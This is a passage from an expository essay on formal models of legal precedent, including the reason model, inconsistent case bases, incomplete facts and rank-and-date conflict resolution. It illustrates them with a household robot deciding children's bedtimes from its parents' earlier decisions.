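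Mullins also describes a practice that could turn the reason model into the a fortiori model. Courts sometimes avoid a precedent by treating one of its facts as necessary to the outcome, even though the earlier court left that fact out of its reason. On Sunday, the robot might decide that Jack had really refused Max because his homework and dinner were both unfinished. Max has now eaten his dinner, so the precedent would no longer apply.

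Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation, and shows that if later courts may always do it, the reason model at its limit forces only what the a fortiori model forces. In the household, six of the twelve forced outcomes would become free. Mullins accepts that courts reinterpret precedents this way, but argues that they are then overruling the precedents within limits rather than distinguishing them. If he is right, the robot is not permitted to do the same, because it has no authority to overrule Jack.

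### Why the standard model permits the same decisions

In Horty's formal version of the standard model, a program rejects a proposed decision if the resulting exceptions would stop any rule from applying to the case it came from. This procedure permits exactly the same decisions as the reason model.

Jo's rule could stop covering Emma only if a later decision added an exception that applied to her. The program adds an exception to the rule only when someone decides against a child even though Jo's reason was present, and the exception is the reason for that decision. For the exception to apply to Emma, that reason must also have been present on her night. Each decision's reason would then have been present in the other's facts, which is exactly when the two decisions contradict each other in the reason model.

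Horty presented the two models and showed that they are equivalent in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*. In *No Reasons*, McBride (2018) makes a similar claim about the original philosophical theories. He argues that Lamond describes Raz's account inaccurately, and that the core of Lamond's account gives the same results as Raz's.

The equivalence helps explain Raz's conditions, which look arbitrary as limits on a power to amend rules. Suppose Jack thinks that chores matter more than age. When the cousin asks to stay up, he can let her because she has done her chores. That would add a new comparison, ranking {p2} above {d1}. But he cannot withdraw Jo's ranking of {p1} above {d1} just because he would have based Jo's decision on a different reason. If we write these rankings as rules, each new comparison may narrow an earlier rule, but the rule must still support the earlier outcomes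 because the old comparisons remain.

Horty argues that Jack should respect Jo's ranking even if he disagrees with it, because the parents are building a shared ordering and each contributes by deciding the cases that come up. He thinks this is a sensible way to combine different people's values, though not the only one. But it does not resolve Alexander and Sherwin's worry about planning, because a new factor against Emma can still leave her bedtime undecided.

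Although the models permit the same decisions, Horty prefers the reason model, partly because it separates distinguishing from overruling more clearly. In the standard model, both change an earlier rule. In the reason model, distinguishing a precedent keeps its ranking of reasons and adds another, while overruling it rejects that ranking.

### Excluding reasons instead of outweighing them

Mullins has also developed a rival reading of the model. On this reading, Jo's decision means that Jack must not treat an unfinished dinner as a ground for refusal when a child is nine or over, rather than that age outweighs an unfinished dinner. The idea comes from Raz, who thought that some reasons for acting are protected, meaning that they come with a further reason to disregard certain opposing considerations.

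Formally, the reason W in a precedent excludes every opposing reason that held in X. Horty's definition ranks these same reasons below W, so the two readings permit the same decisions. Jack may not refuse Max on {d1} under either reading.

The readings differ over what Jack has to think. If precedent sets priorities, he must reason as though age mattered more than dinner. If it excludes reasons, he can still believe that dinner matters more, and even say so, while letting Emma stay up. English judges have followed precedents they called fallacious or close to absurd, and Mullins thinks exclusion describes their position better. But a defender of priorities can say that these judges put the precedent's priorities ahead of their own, which leads to the same decisions.

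The difference matters in practice when someone tries to connect comparisons from separate cases. Suppose the parents refuse to let the cousin stay up on Monday because she hasn't finished her dinner, which ranks dinner above chores. On another night they let her stay up despite a cold because she has done her chores, which ranks chores above a cold. Jo has already ranked age above dinner. Now Emma has a cold and has not done her chores, but she has eaten her dinner and finished her homework. Does her age outweigh the cold?

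Nobody has compared age with a cold, so Horty's model lets the robot decide either way. One could add transitivity, the principle that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Since age ranks above dinner, dinner above chores and chores above a cold, age would then rank above a cold, and the robot would have to let Emma stay up.

The exclusion reading does not support this step. Age may rule out dinner as a ground for refusal, and chores may rule out a cold, but it does not follow that age rules out a cold. In Horty's own example, a colonel tells a soldier to ignore a major's orders because the major is drunk. The soldier should not conclude that he may also ignore a captain's orders, even though a captain ranks below a major.

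Horty has doubts about adding transitivity even to the priority reading, because the comparisons may come from different people. If Jo made two of them and Jack made the third, the robot might rank age above a cold even though neither parent does.

Mullins suggests that courts may need both readings. Exclusion suits strictly binding precedents, because the later court's own view of the reasons is irrelevant. Priorities suit persuasive precedents, which a court should take seriously but may reject for a good enough reason, even when it cannot distinguish them. The robot might treat the parents' decisions as strictly binding and a visiting grandmother's as persuasive. If her decisions conflicted with theirs, it would follow the parents, however good her reasons were.

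## Senses in which the definition could be stable

A definition can have one of four kinds of stability without having the others. The robot has two decisions in its memory, and the parents will make more. Before trusting it for years, they would want to know that it will never reach an evening when every answer contradicts one of their decisions. Emma would want an answer she could rely on last month to hold this month. Both children might object if their bedtimes depended on which parent was home first. The robot will also have to answer some questions before it knows all the facts, so it needs a way to tell when a missing fact could matter.

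### There is always a consistent decision

Strict rules can leave a decision-maker with no permissible answer. If Jo's rule and Jack's rule had no exceptions, both would have applied to Max's evening, and any decision would have broken one of them. This cannot happen in the reason model if the case base is consistent to begin with.

To see why, suppose that it did happen in some new situation Y. Let P be the set of all factors in Y that favour staying up, and D the set of all those that favour going to bed. Precedent would have to force both outcomes at once:

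- Some precedent (X, W, allowed) forces permission, so W is present in Y and D lies within X.
- Some precedent (X′, W′, refused) forces refusal, so W′ is present in Y and P lies within X′.

W contains only factors for staying up, so it lies within P, and therefore within X′. Similarly, W′ lies within D, and therefore within X. Each decision's reason was present in the other's facts, so the two precedents already contradicted each other before anyone asked about Y.

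The proof also gives the robot a procedure. The robot tests whether it may refuse on D, and if some precedent excludes this, it may allow on P. Either way, the enlarged case base is still consistent, so the same argument applies the next night. The complete set of answers that Liu and colleagues showed exists could leave some evenings undetermined, but the robot could give each of the sixteen evenings a yes or a no by going through them in turn.

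This guarantees a consistent outcome, but it does not guarantee that every reason for that outcome is acceptable. The proof also depends on the case base being consistent at the start, and real collections of decisions are often inconsistent.

### Later cases cannot reverse a forced outcome

Logicians call a form of reasoning monotonic if new premises never take away an old conclusion. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* that, in the a fortiori model, adding cases to a case base never removes a forced outcome. The proof is that a single precedent is enough to force an outcome, and that precedent remains when cases are added. The reason model also tests precedents one at a time, so the same proof works for it.

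A new case could force the opposite outcome as well only if it contradicted an old one, and the reason model forbids adding such cases. Emma's permission on Saturday therefore stands unless someone overrules Jo.

The parents' freedom, on the other hand, can only shrink, because whenever they decide a free situation, they settle at least that one. After the decisions about Emma and Max, four of the sixteen evenings are free, and all four involve a child under nine with no unfinished homework. If the parents refuse the young cousin on Monday because of her dinner, they also settle the evening on which such a child has done no chores and left her dinner, so two free evenings remain.

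### Following a precedent can also change the law

In the reason model, which Horty also set out with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, a court changes the law when it follows a precedent on new facts, just as it does when it distinguishes one. Its decision strikes a new balance of reasons, which later courts have to respect along with the earlier one.

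Suppose that on the day after Jo's decision, before Jack had refused anyone, the next child to ask is nine, has done no chores, and has finished neither dinner nor homework. The situation is {p1, d1, d2}. Jo's decision does not require Jack to give permission, because Emma had no unfinished homework, and he could refuse on that ground. Instead he follows Jo's rule and says yes because the child is nine.

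The rule still reads "nine or over, therefore allowed", but the household now ranks {p1} above {d2}, and even above {d1, d2}. When Max asks the following night, Jack can no longer use his homework as a reason to refuse him. Jo's decision alone forced the outcome on four of the sixteen evenings, and the two decisions together force it on eight, which is every evening on which the child is nine or over.

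So the robot is not being cautious if it applies a case rule wherever the rule's words fit, at least if its own decisions count as precedents. Each time it applies Jo's rule to a child with a new factor against staying up, it reduces the parents' freedom to distinguish her decision.

Decisions that the case base already forces are safer. If the robot makes a forced decision and gives the same reason as the precedent that forced it, adding the new case forces no new decisions. Any situation the new case covers contains the precedent's reason and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked, so the precedent already covered it.

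Even here the robot can change the law by giving a different reason. Suppose Emma's first night repeats exactly. Precedent requires the robot to let her stay up, but it records "chores done" as its reason instead of her age. This is consistent with the earlier decisions, because the only refusal so far was for unfinished homework and Emma has no unfinished homework. Yet finished chores now outweigh an unfinished dinner, which neither parent ever decided, and the robot will have to let the cousin stay up on Monday. A robot that is only applying a precedent should therefore copy the precedent's reason into its record.

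### A method that always answers

A method that may decline to answer can more easily avoid ever reversing its answers. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) studies a method that must always answer. It starts from a default outcome, such as that an accused person is innocent, and treats the default and each past case as arguments. A case attacks a less specific case, one that has only some of its features, if the two had opposite outcomes and no case with the attacker's outcome lies between them. For a new situation, the method first drops every past case with a feature that the situation lacks. It then accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, rejects those they attack, and repeats this with the remaining arguments until nothing changes. The default outcome stands if the method accepts it.

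Paulino-Passos and Toni illustrate the method with a toy legal system containing four decisions:

| Features | Decision |
|---|---|
| homicide | guilty |
| homicide; self-defence | not guilty |
| defamation | guilty |
| defamation; the allegation was true | not guilty |

Suppose one defendant has killed someone in self-defence and defamed someone. A court using the method convicts him, because he has no defence to the defamation charge. Another defendant has done the same things, but her allegation was true. If the court hears her case first, it acquits her, because she has a defence to each charge.

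Now suppose the court has already convicted the first defendant. That case has all the features of the earlier self-defence case and one more, so it attacks the earlier acquittal. The acquittal then no longer counters the homicide case, and the method predicts a conviction for the second defendant. The court has followed the method's prediction each time, but the second verdict depends on the order of the hearings.

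The method lacks cautious monotonicity. If a case base supports two conclusions, adding one of them to the case base should not lose the other. This is a weaker requirement than full monotonicity, which Paulino-Passos and Toni do not ask for. Before the self-defence acquittal, the method would have convicted anyone who had committed homicide, whatever the circumstances. The acquittal rightly reversed that prediction for people who had acted in self-defence. Paulino-Passos and Toni object to a reversal caused by adding a decision the method had already predicted.

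They found the same fault when they applied the method to 32 American trade-secret cases. They constructed two new disputes that were identical except that one had an extra factor favouring the defendant. The method predicted that the plaintiff would win the dispute without that factor and lose the other. Once they had added the predicted win to the case base, the method predicted that the plaintiff would win both. The plaintiff's lawyer could therefore have won both disputes simply by having the one without the extra factor heard first.

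To repair the method, Paulino-Passos and Toni store only cases that are "surprising" and "sufficient". A case is surprising if the method would have predicted a different outcome without it, and sufficient if the method predicts the right outcome once it is included. Their program works from the least specific cases to the most specific and adds only those it would otherwise have got wrong. It correctly predicts the first defendant's conviction and so never stores it, which means the second defendant goes free whichever case the court hears first. They prove that the repaired method is cautiously monotonic, though a surprising decision can still reverse its predictions.

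Suppose the reason model counts homicide and defamation as factors for conviction, and self-defence and truth as factors for acquittal, and that each earlier court cited the factors on the winning side. Both defendants' cases are then free, because no court has weighed two crimes together against a defence. If the court convicts the first defendant because of the defamation, the second defendant's case is still free, since her allegation was true and his was not. Nothing is reversed, but the court also gets no guidance about either defendant.

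### Which parent decides first

The reason model returns the same answers for a given set of cases whatever order they arrived in, because its definitions do not use dates. Order still matters while cases are being decided, because an early decision limits what people may decide later.

Suppose Jo thinks a child's age matters more than an unfinished dinner, and Jack thinks the opposite. Jo was at home when Emma first asked, just after her ninth birthday, so age ranks above dinner, and Jack has to respect that. Had Jack been at home, he would have refused Emma because of her dinner. His decision would have ranked {d1} above everything in Emma's favour and forced a refusal on all eight evenings with an unfinished dinner. On two of those, {p1, d1} and {p1, p2, d1}, Jo's decision forces permission, so Emma's bedtime on such evenings depends on who was at home when she first asked.

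This is arbitrary, but the parents disagree, and only one of them can have their way on any one evening. If neither bound the other, the answer each night would depend on who was at home, and Emma would soon learn to ask when it was Jo. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* connects the justification of precedent with social coordination. On this view, the important thing is for the household to settle on one ranking of age and dinner that everyone can plan around. Chance then affects the result only once, when the question first comes up.

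This is a good reason to have a fixed ranking, but it does not show that the first ranking is likely to be the best. The parents could coordinate just as well by tossing a coin. If Jack is right about dinner, the household will keep making the same mistake until someone overrules Jo.

The children can also take advantage of the order. If Max knows a question is still open and Jo is likely to be sympathetic, he should ask her first, on an evening when his case looks strong. He can't do as much as the trade-secrets lawyer, though. Once a precedent forces the answer, he gains nothing by choosing when to ask. And if the parents rank the reasons the same way and would give the same reasons for their decisions, it makes no difference which of them he asks.

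### When some of the facts are missing

New facts can undo a forced outcome, although new cases cannot. Suppose the robot knows on Saturday that Emma is nine and has done her chores and eaten her dinner, but it has not checked her homework. If it treats anything it hasn't checked as absent, it will conclude that permission is forced. If it then finds her homework unfinished, refusal is forced instead. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever some factors are still undecided, and they regard a forced outcome in that situation as tentative.

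*Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) gives a way to tell when it is safe to stop looking for more facts. It lists the possible values of each feature; for example, Emma's homework may be finished or unfinished. A completion is a full description of the situation that picks one possible value for each feature. The situation is stable if the case base gives the same answer for every completion, even if that answer is "undecided". In an unstable situation, a missing fact is relevant if changing that fact alone would change the answer in at least one completion.

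The definitions use the a fortiori model, but they also work for the reason model once each precedent is reduced to its stated reason.

The answer for Emma's Saturday is unstable because it is yes if she has finished her homework and no if she hasn't. The robot should ask her whether her homework is finished. If it learns that the homework is unfinished, the answer is no in every completion, so the robot doesn't need to find out whether she has done her chores.

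With only the two original decisions, the robot never needs to ask about chores or dinner. It can first ask whether the child's homework is finished, and if not, the answer is no. If the homework is finished, the robot asks whether the child is at least nine. If so, the answer is yes, and if not, the robot is free to decide. Asking these two questions gives the same answers as the reason model on all sixteen evenings. The questions will change as the parents make more decisions. For example, if they refuse the cousin because of her dinner, the robot will have to start asking younger children about theirs.

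Odekerken and her colleagues developed these ideas for a system that helps analysts at a national police force classify fraudulent web shops. The force uses a simplified version. A program can easily collect some facts about a shop, such as the number of complaints against it, but others take an analyst's time. For example, someone has to start a payment to find out whether a payment option is fake.

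In one example, a shop has six complaints and no trustmark, which is a certificate from a company that vouches for web shops. The program has found no page of terms and conditions, but may have missed one, and nobody has tested the payment option. An earlier shop had fewer complaints and did have a page of terms, but still counted as fraudulent because it had a fake payment option and no trustmark. If the new shop's payment option is also fake, that precedent forces the same classification whether or not the shop has terms. If the payment option is genuine, the case is undecided. The analyst should therefore test the payment option rather than look for the terms.

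Stability of this kind covers only the unknown facts that someone has listed, so it gives no protection against an omission like the eclipse.

### What the computation costs

When all the facts are known, the robot needs only one pass through the case base. It can stop at the first precedent that forces an outcome, because no other precedent in a consistent case base will force the opposite. With a thousand decisions and twenty factors, this takes at most about twenty thousand comparisons.

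Handling missing facts seems to take much more computation. The obvious method is to run the basic test on every completion, and each unknown feature multiplies the number of completions. Odekerken and colleagues give the example of six unknown features with six possible values each, which would require 46,656 runs.

For yes-or-no factors, two runs are enough to check stability. The robot first assumes the worst for the child, with every unknown factor in favour of staying up absent and every unknown factor against it present. If precedent forces permission in this case, it forces permission in every completion, because the others are all at least as favourable to the child. The robot then assumes the best for the child. If precedent forces refusal in this case, it forces refusal in every completion. If precedent leaves the robot free to decide either way in both runs, the robot is also free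 in every completion between them. Otherwise the two runs give different answers, and the situation is unstable.

The shortcut works less well when a feature has values that nobody has ranked against each other. Suppose the parents think a documentary and a cup final are both better reasons for staying up than a cartoon, but have not ranked the two against each other. If the robot does not know which one Emma wants to watch, there is no single best or worst case to test. Each further feature of this kind doubles the number of extreme cases.

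Probably no program can avoid this altogether. Odekerken and colleagues prove that deciding whether a situation is stable for a particular side is coNP-complete, and that deciding whether it is unstable, or whether a missing fact is relevant, is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves these problems quickly on every input, and most computer scientists think that none exists. Checking whether a situation is stably undecided is still easy, because the program only has to confirm, for each precedent in turn, that no completion could bring the situation under it.

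The proof that stability is hard to test starts from a standard hard problem, which is deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula is always true. The formula is made of alternatives, each of which lists some variables that must be true and some that must be false. Each variable becomes a feature with two unranked values, true and false, and each alternative becomes a precedent for the same side. A new situation in which all the values are unknown is stable for that side exactly when the formula is true however one fills in the variables. A fast general test for stability would therefore also be a fast test for whether such formulas are always true.

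If every feature's possible values include a best one for each side, the tests for stability and relevance both run in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Yes-or-no factors always meet this condition, and so do plain quantities such as a number of complaints.

### Deciding without finding out

The robot may have to answer Emma before anyone can check her homework. If it stores that answer as a precedent, the record won't show whether the homework was done. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) treats the outcome of such a case as applying to every combination of values the missing facts could have. An incomplete record therefore makes a precedent stronger. If Jo let Emma stay up without asking about her homework, that decision counts as permission whether or not the homework was done.

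This makes sense if Jo thought the homework did not matter, but much less sense if she checked, found it finished and forgot to write that down. Her decision would then cover a child with unfinished homework and contradict Jack's refusal of Max, even though the parents never disagreed.

The later *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024) adds a test for what it calls possibility, which is whether an unstable case can be decided a particular way without making the case base inconsistent. On Saturday, with Emma's homework unchecked, neither outcome would pass if the decision had to hold whether or not she had finished it. Permission would cover a child with unfinished homework, which Jack's decision excludes, and refusal would cover a nine-year-old with nothing against her, which Jo's decision excludes.

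The proof that there is always a consistent decision assumed that the robot knew which factors were present. If it doesn't know, the robot can have no consistent decision available even though the parents have never contradicted each other. It then has to find out about the homework before it answers, or answer Emma for tonight only and keep the decision out of the case base.

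## Conflicting precedents and mistaken ones

The robot can always find a consistent decision if its case base is consistent to begin with. Suppose it is not. Emma's friend Lena, who is also nine, comes to stay. She has done her chores, left some of her dinner and has no homework, so her situation is exactly Emma's on the first night. Jack hasn't heard what Jo told Emma, and he sends Lena to bed because of the dinner. The household now has a third case:

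- Lena: ({p1, p2, d1}, {d1}, refused)

Jo ranked {p1} and {p1, p2} above {d1}, but Jack ranked {d1} above both. Jack's decision is in the robot's memory, although the reason model did not permit it.

Under the original definition, the robot may make a decision only if the case base is consistent afterwards. No decision can now meet this condition, because the two rulings on dinner contradict each other whatever the robot adds. On Sunday, when Max has eaten his dinner and the only question is his homework, the robot may neither allow nor refuse. Because an outcome counts as forced when its opposite is not permitted, both outcomes are forced on all sixteen evenings.

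### How conflicts arise

Morello and Ciabattoni (2025), in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, give several reasons why a case base can become inconsistent. People with different values may decide similar cases differently, and even one person may decide a borderline case either way. The factors may also be too coarse to record a difference that mattered. Morello and Ciabattoni found this in American rulings on whether police had good enough grounds to detain a driver suspected of carrying drugs. In some cases the only recorded factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, and the police won. In others the police had that factor and more in their favour, but lost. According to the opinions, the factor could mean a strong smell of marijuana in the first group but only a faint odour or some syringes in the second.

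*The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) tested several methods on 201 of these rulings. Each test set aside a fifth of the rulings as test cases and used the rest as precedents under the a fortiori model. A method that gives an answer only when all applicable precedents support the same outcome decided about 69% of the test cases. Methods that also give an answer when precedents conflict decided up to 86%. So the applicable precedents conflicted in roughly one test case in six.

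### Adding no new contradictions

*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto 2022) develops a suggestion by Horty for handling such collections. A later decision may leave the case base inconsistent, but it must not add a new contradiction. A contradiction is a pair of opposing reasons that the cases rank in both orders. The household's case base has two, {p1} against {d1} and {p1, p2} against {d1}. If a case base has no contradictions, this rule is the same as the old requirement that decisions keep it consistent.

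Suppose Emma's first night repeats exactly. The robot may decide either way, but precedent still limits the reasons it can give. It may let her stay up because she is nine, which follows Jo's ranking, or refuse her because of her dinner, which follows Jack's. But it may not let her stay up because she has done her chores. Jack refused Lena although she had done hers, so he ranked {d1} above {p2}, and nobody has yet ranked them the other way.

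Canavotto proves a shortcut for checking the new requirement, using two relations between a precedent and a proposed decision:

- A precedent *defeats* the decision if it had the opposite outcome and the reason for each was present in the other's facts.
- A precedent *supports* the decision if it had the same outcome, its reason is part of the proposed reason, and its facts included every opposing factor in the new situation.

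The robot may make any decision except one that some precedent defeats and none supports. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of cases, as it did for a consistent case base.

Canavotto also proves that some decision is always permitted, however inconsistent the case base. Suppose the robot can either let a child stay up, based on all the factors in her favour, or refuse, based on all the factors against her. Any precedent that defeats the first decision supports the second, because the conditions for defeating one are then the same as those for supporting the other. So if precedent rules out letting her stay up, the robot may refuse.

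The same reasoning gives a simple test for forced outcomes. For a consistent case base, one precedent was enough if its reason was present in the new situation and the situation had no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Now an outcome is forced if at least one precedent meets this test for it and no precedent meets it for the opposite outcome. With Lena's case included, the sixteen evenings come out as follows:

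| | No d-factor | d1 only | d2 only | d1 and d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No p-factor** | free | refused | refused | refused |
| **p2 only** | free | refused | refused | refused |
| **p1 only** | allowed | free | refused | refused |
| **p1 and p2** | allowed | free | refused | refused |

Only the four evenings in the "d1 only" column have changed. Emma can still stay up on Saturday, and Max must still go to bed on Sunday. The contradiction over dinner does not affect questions about homework.

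On two of the four evenings, Jo's decision used to require the robot to give permission, and now the robot is free to decide either way. On the other two, the robot used to be free to decide and must now refuse. One of those is Monday, when the young cousin has done her chores but not finished her dinner. The robot must refuse her because Jack refused Lena, who had more in her favour, and Jo's decision does not help the cousin, who is under nine. Jack was not entitled to refuse Lena, yet his refusal now determines the outcome on an evening that neither parent had decided.

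Forced outcomes still stay forced as long as later decisions meet the new requirement. If refusing a child would add a new contradiction today, it will still do so after any number of permitted decisions, because no permitted decision can add that contradiction first. Emma lost her guarantee only because Jack broke the requirement when he refused Lena.

### Counting the precedents on each side

When every available decision contradicts some precedent but both outcomes are permitted, Canavotto suggests ranking one decision above another if fewer precedents defeat it and at least as many support it. On a repeat of Emma's first night, allowing her because of her age and refusing her because of her dinner are each supported by one precedent and defeated by one, so they tie.

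If the robot breaks the tie by refusing Emma and stores the refusal, precedents for refusing will outnumber those against it the next time. An arbitrary choice will have created that majority, although neither parent has said anything more about dinner. Morello and Ciabattoni acknowledge that their own methods have a related weakness, because many weak precedents can outweigh a strong one.

To reduce this effect, Morello and colleagues weight each precedent by how often the rulings in other cases it applied to agreed with it, and drop precedents that largely duplicate others. In the drug cases, this method predicted the courts' rulings about as well as a simple majority vote, and both were slightly better than a standard machine-learning method. These are only predictions, though, and in a semantics of precedent the robot is still free to decide either way.

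### Using rank and date

Courts usually settle conflicts by asking who made each decision and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, turned this practice into a formal procedure, which they revised in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025). In outline, a court with a new case does the following:

1. It collects the earlier cases that apply to the facts and come from courts whose decisions bind it.
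2. It removes any case that a later decision has overruled. A higher court can overrule a lower one, and a court can overrule itself if its own decisions do not bind it.
3. It removes any of its own past decisions that disregarded a binding precedent without the authority to do so. Lawyers call such a decision *per incuriam*.
4. From the cases that remain, it follows the most recent decision of the highest court.

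A program can work out which decisions were overruled or made *per incuriam* from the ranks, dates and outcomes, so nobody has to mark them. To do this, it has to trace chains of cases. If a decision appears to overrule an earlier one but itself disregarded a binding precedent, it overrules nothing and the earlier decision still binds. A court that departs from a precedent makes no mistake if another court had already validly overruled that precedent.

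The third step covers only the court's own mistakes because a lower court may not ignore a higher court's decision, even one made *per incuriam*. Di Florio and colleagues take this rule from English law. The Court of Appeal may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions, but in *Cassell v Broome* it could not disregard one by the House of Lords.

In the household, we can treat the parents as a single court whose decisions bind themselves and the robot. Jack's refusal of Lena was *per incuriam*, because it disregarded Jo's decision about Emma. If the facts of Emma's first night recur while a parent is at home, the parent discards Lena's case and must let Emma stay up. The robot may not discard a parent's decision, so it has to keep both cases, follow the later one and send Emma to bed.

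| | No new contradictions | Rank and date, parent decides | Rank and date, robot decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma's first night again | free | allowed | refused |
| The cousin on Monday | refused | free | refused |

It seems perverse to make the robot follow the decision that the program has identified as a mistake. The designers could let the robot skip any decision made *per incuriam*, but that would give it a power over the parents' decisions that English law denies to lower courts. They could instead have the robot tell the parents about the conflict, so that one of them can settle it.

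Canavotto's method needs only the facts, reason and outcome of each case. The method based on rank and date also needs the date of each decision, the court that made it and the courts it binds. The drug rulings that Morello and colleagues used had no dates, so this method could not have resolved the conflicts between them. Even with full information, it may return both outcomes, because two courts of the same rank may decide opposite ways at the same time. Di Florio and colleagues suggest that decisions in the same week could count as simultaneous, since the second court may not have had time to read the first court's reasons.

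*Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) adds case rules and lets courts decide a case through a series of smaller questions. A precedent may then lose its force on one question and still bind on another. The paper uses the same test as Canavotto for when two decisions conflict, so a program could use rank and date to remove some precedents and then apply her requirement to the rest. *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) uses a logic that settles conflicts between rules with a ranking it takes as given.

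### Following a decision one thinks is wrong

Jack refused Lena because he didn't know about Jo's decision. Suppose he had known, but thought that Jo was wrong about dinner. Why should he follow her decision?

*Reason and Precedent in the Law* presents the difficulty as a paradox. Judges are not irrational, yet they follow precedent, which seems irrational because it means accepting another judge's idea in place of their own. On Mullins's exclusion reading of the reason model, however, Jack can let Lena stay up while still thinking Jo was wrong. He then needs a reason to act on Jo's judgment, but not a reason to believe it.

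One such reason is that like cases should be treated alike. If Jack refuses Lena, she can ask how she differs from Emma, and he can only say that a different parent was at home. Alexander and Sherwin's objection to repeating mistakes is persuasive when everyone can see which decision was the mistake. But Jack and Jo disagree about that, and Lena has no reason to accept Jack's view over Jo's.

Another reason to keep a precedent is that people may have relied on it. If Emma has told Lena that nine-year-olds may stay up, they may have planned to watch a film. Jack then has a good reason to warn the children before he changes the practice, but a weaker reason never to change it.

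Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* gives another reason for Jack to follow decisions he disagrees with, which is the value of sharing a ranking with Jo. If they each followed only the decisions they agreed with, they would have two private rankings. The argument is stronger for the robot, because the parents want it to act on their values. If it set aside the decisions it thought wrong, it would replace some of their values with its own.

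But the rule that protects Emma's permission from later decisions also protects bad decisions. Suppose Jack regrets refusing Max, because the homework would have taken only ten minutes. That refusal forces a refusal on all eight evenings with unfinished homework. Distinguishing helps only when a new factor is present, so a child whose evening is exactly like Max's will always get the same answer.

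The mistake may also become harder to correct. More people come to rely on the decision, which strengthens the case for keeping it even though the decision is no better. Each time the robot follows Jack's rule where it could have distinguished his decision, it extends the mistake. Jack could have limited the damage by citing a narrower reason, but if he had been right, that reason would have given the parents less guidance.

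Mistakes about the facts can do less harm in later cases than mistakes about the ranking. Suppose Max had finished his homework but Jack had not noticed. Jack was unfair to Max, but he may still think that unfinished homework outweighs age. If so, the robot has learned nothing false about his priorities. Factual mistakes may do more harm to a language model that learns from past cases, because a wrongly labelled case can teach it the wrong pattern.

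### Why the robot may distinguish but not overrule

The decision-maker's label for a decision does not determine whether the decision adds to a precedent's ranking or rejects it. If Jack had told Lena that her case was different from Emma's, he would still have contradicted Jo, because the two cases did not differ in any relevant way.

A program can therefore stop the robot from contradicting the parents without judging whether they were right. It tests each proposed decision before the robot acts and blocks any that would add a contradiction. The robot can still distinguish a precedent on a child's behalf when the facts justify it. It needs a parent to correct a precedent it cannot distinguish, so someone must be able to bring the problem to a parent.

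Overruling a precedent takes more care than just deleting it, because other answers may depend on it. If the parents agree with Jack about dinner, they might delete Jo's decision about Emma. That removes the contradiction, but it also removes the only case in which either parent let a child stay up. On Saturday, Emma has done everything asked of her and nothing counts against her, yet precedent no longer forces the robot to let her stay up. The parents can avoid this by replacing the old decision with a new one, for example that a child of nine or over may stay up if nothing counts against her.

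If they delete Lena's case instead, the original answers return on all sixteen evenings. Monday is free again, and Emma may stay up even if she leaves some of her dinner.

The parents could also let the robot overrule its own past decisions, since this need not reject any of the parents' own decisions. It would help the robot correct its mistakes before they spread, but the children could then rely less on what it had told them.

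These limits would not constrain the robot much if it could also invent factors. To avoid following a precedent, it could cite the colour of Max's pyjamas as a reason for staying up, point out that no earlier case had included that factor, and distinguish the precedent. The program would find no contradiction, because it takes the list of factors as given.

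## Describing a situation: where the factors come from

A robot can escape any precedent if it can invent factors, and otherwise it depends on whoever wrote its list. A more general objection is that endlessly many ways of deciding later evenings will agree with the parents' decisions, however many they make. The reason model narrows these down only after someone has listed the factors and the side each one favours, and the decisions do not supply that list. The program therefore only works out the consequences of a difficult judgment that a person made while writing the list, and has not really computed what precedent requires.

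Philosophers call this kind of problem underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one answer.

### How much the list settles

The objection starts from a true premise, that many rules fit the same decisions. Jo and Jack have decided two of the sixteen evenings. There are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to answer yes or no on the other fourteen, and all of them agree with both decisions. If we allow features that are not on the list, the number of rules that fit is unlimited. For example, "Do as the parents would until New Year's Day, and the opposite after that" fits everything they have decided this year.

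Once we add the four factors, the side each one favors and the parents' stated reasons, only six of the 16,384 possible sets of answers remain. The answers for twelve evenings are forced. There are sixteen ways to answer the other four, but ten are ruled out because they let one child stay up while refusing another with a stronger case.

The answer also depends on which list of factors we use. Suppose Emma left her dinner on Jo's night because she doesn't like fish. The next week, everything is the same except that she leaves it because she feels unwell. The robot could record the unfinished dinner or whether she felt unwell.

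| Factor on the list | Jo's night | Next week | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| dinner unfinished, against staying up | present | present | permission forced |
| felt unwell, against staying up | absent | present | free |
| felt unwell, for staying up | absent | present | permission forced |

In the second row, illness counts as a reason for sleep. The third row suits a family that lets a sick child lie on the sofa and watch television. All three descriptions are accurate, and the program applies the same test to each.

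Precedents can supply some of the factors on the list, so the objection is weakest where it claims they do not. Jo gave Emma's age as a reason for staying up, and Jack gave Max's homework as a reason against, so their decisions supply two factors and the side each one favours. Neither parent mentioned dinner or chores, but whoever recorded the evenings thought those mattered too.

### Two lists for trade secrets

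Judges usually explain their decisions at greater length than Jo and Jack do, and researchers have drawn up lists of factors from these explanations. The best-known lists cover American trade-secret law, which lets a company sue someone who wrongly takes or uses valuable information the company has tried to keep secret.

In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that constructs arguments about such disputes from 33 past cases. Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy* why the program could not simply compare the facts. No everyday measure of similarity would group a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn with a car, but in one line of cases courts treated them as relevantly similar because all of them were dangerous without looking it.

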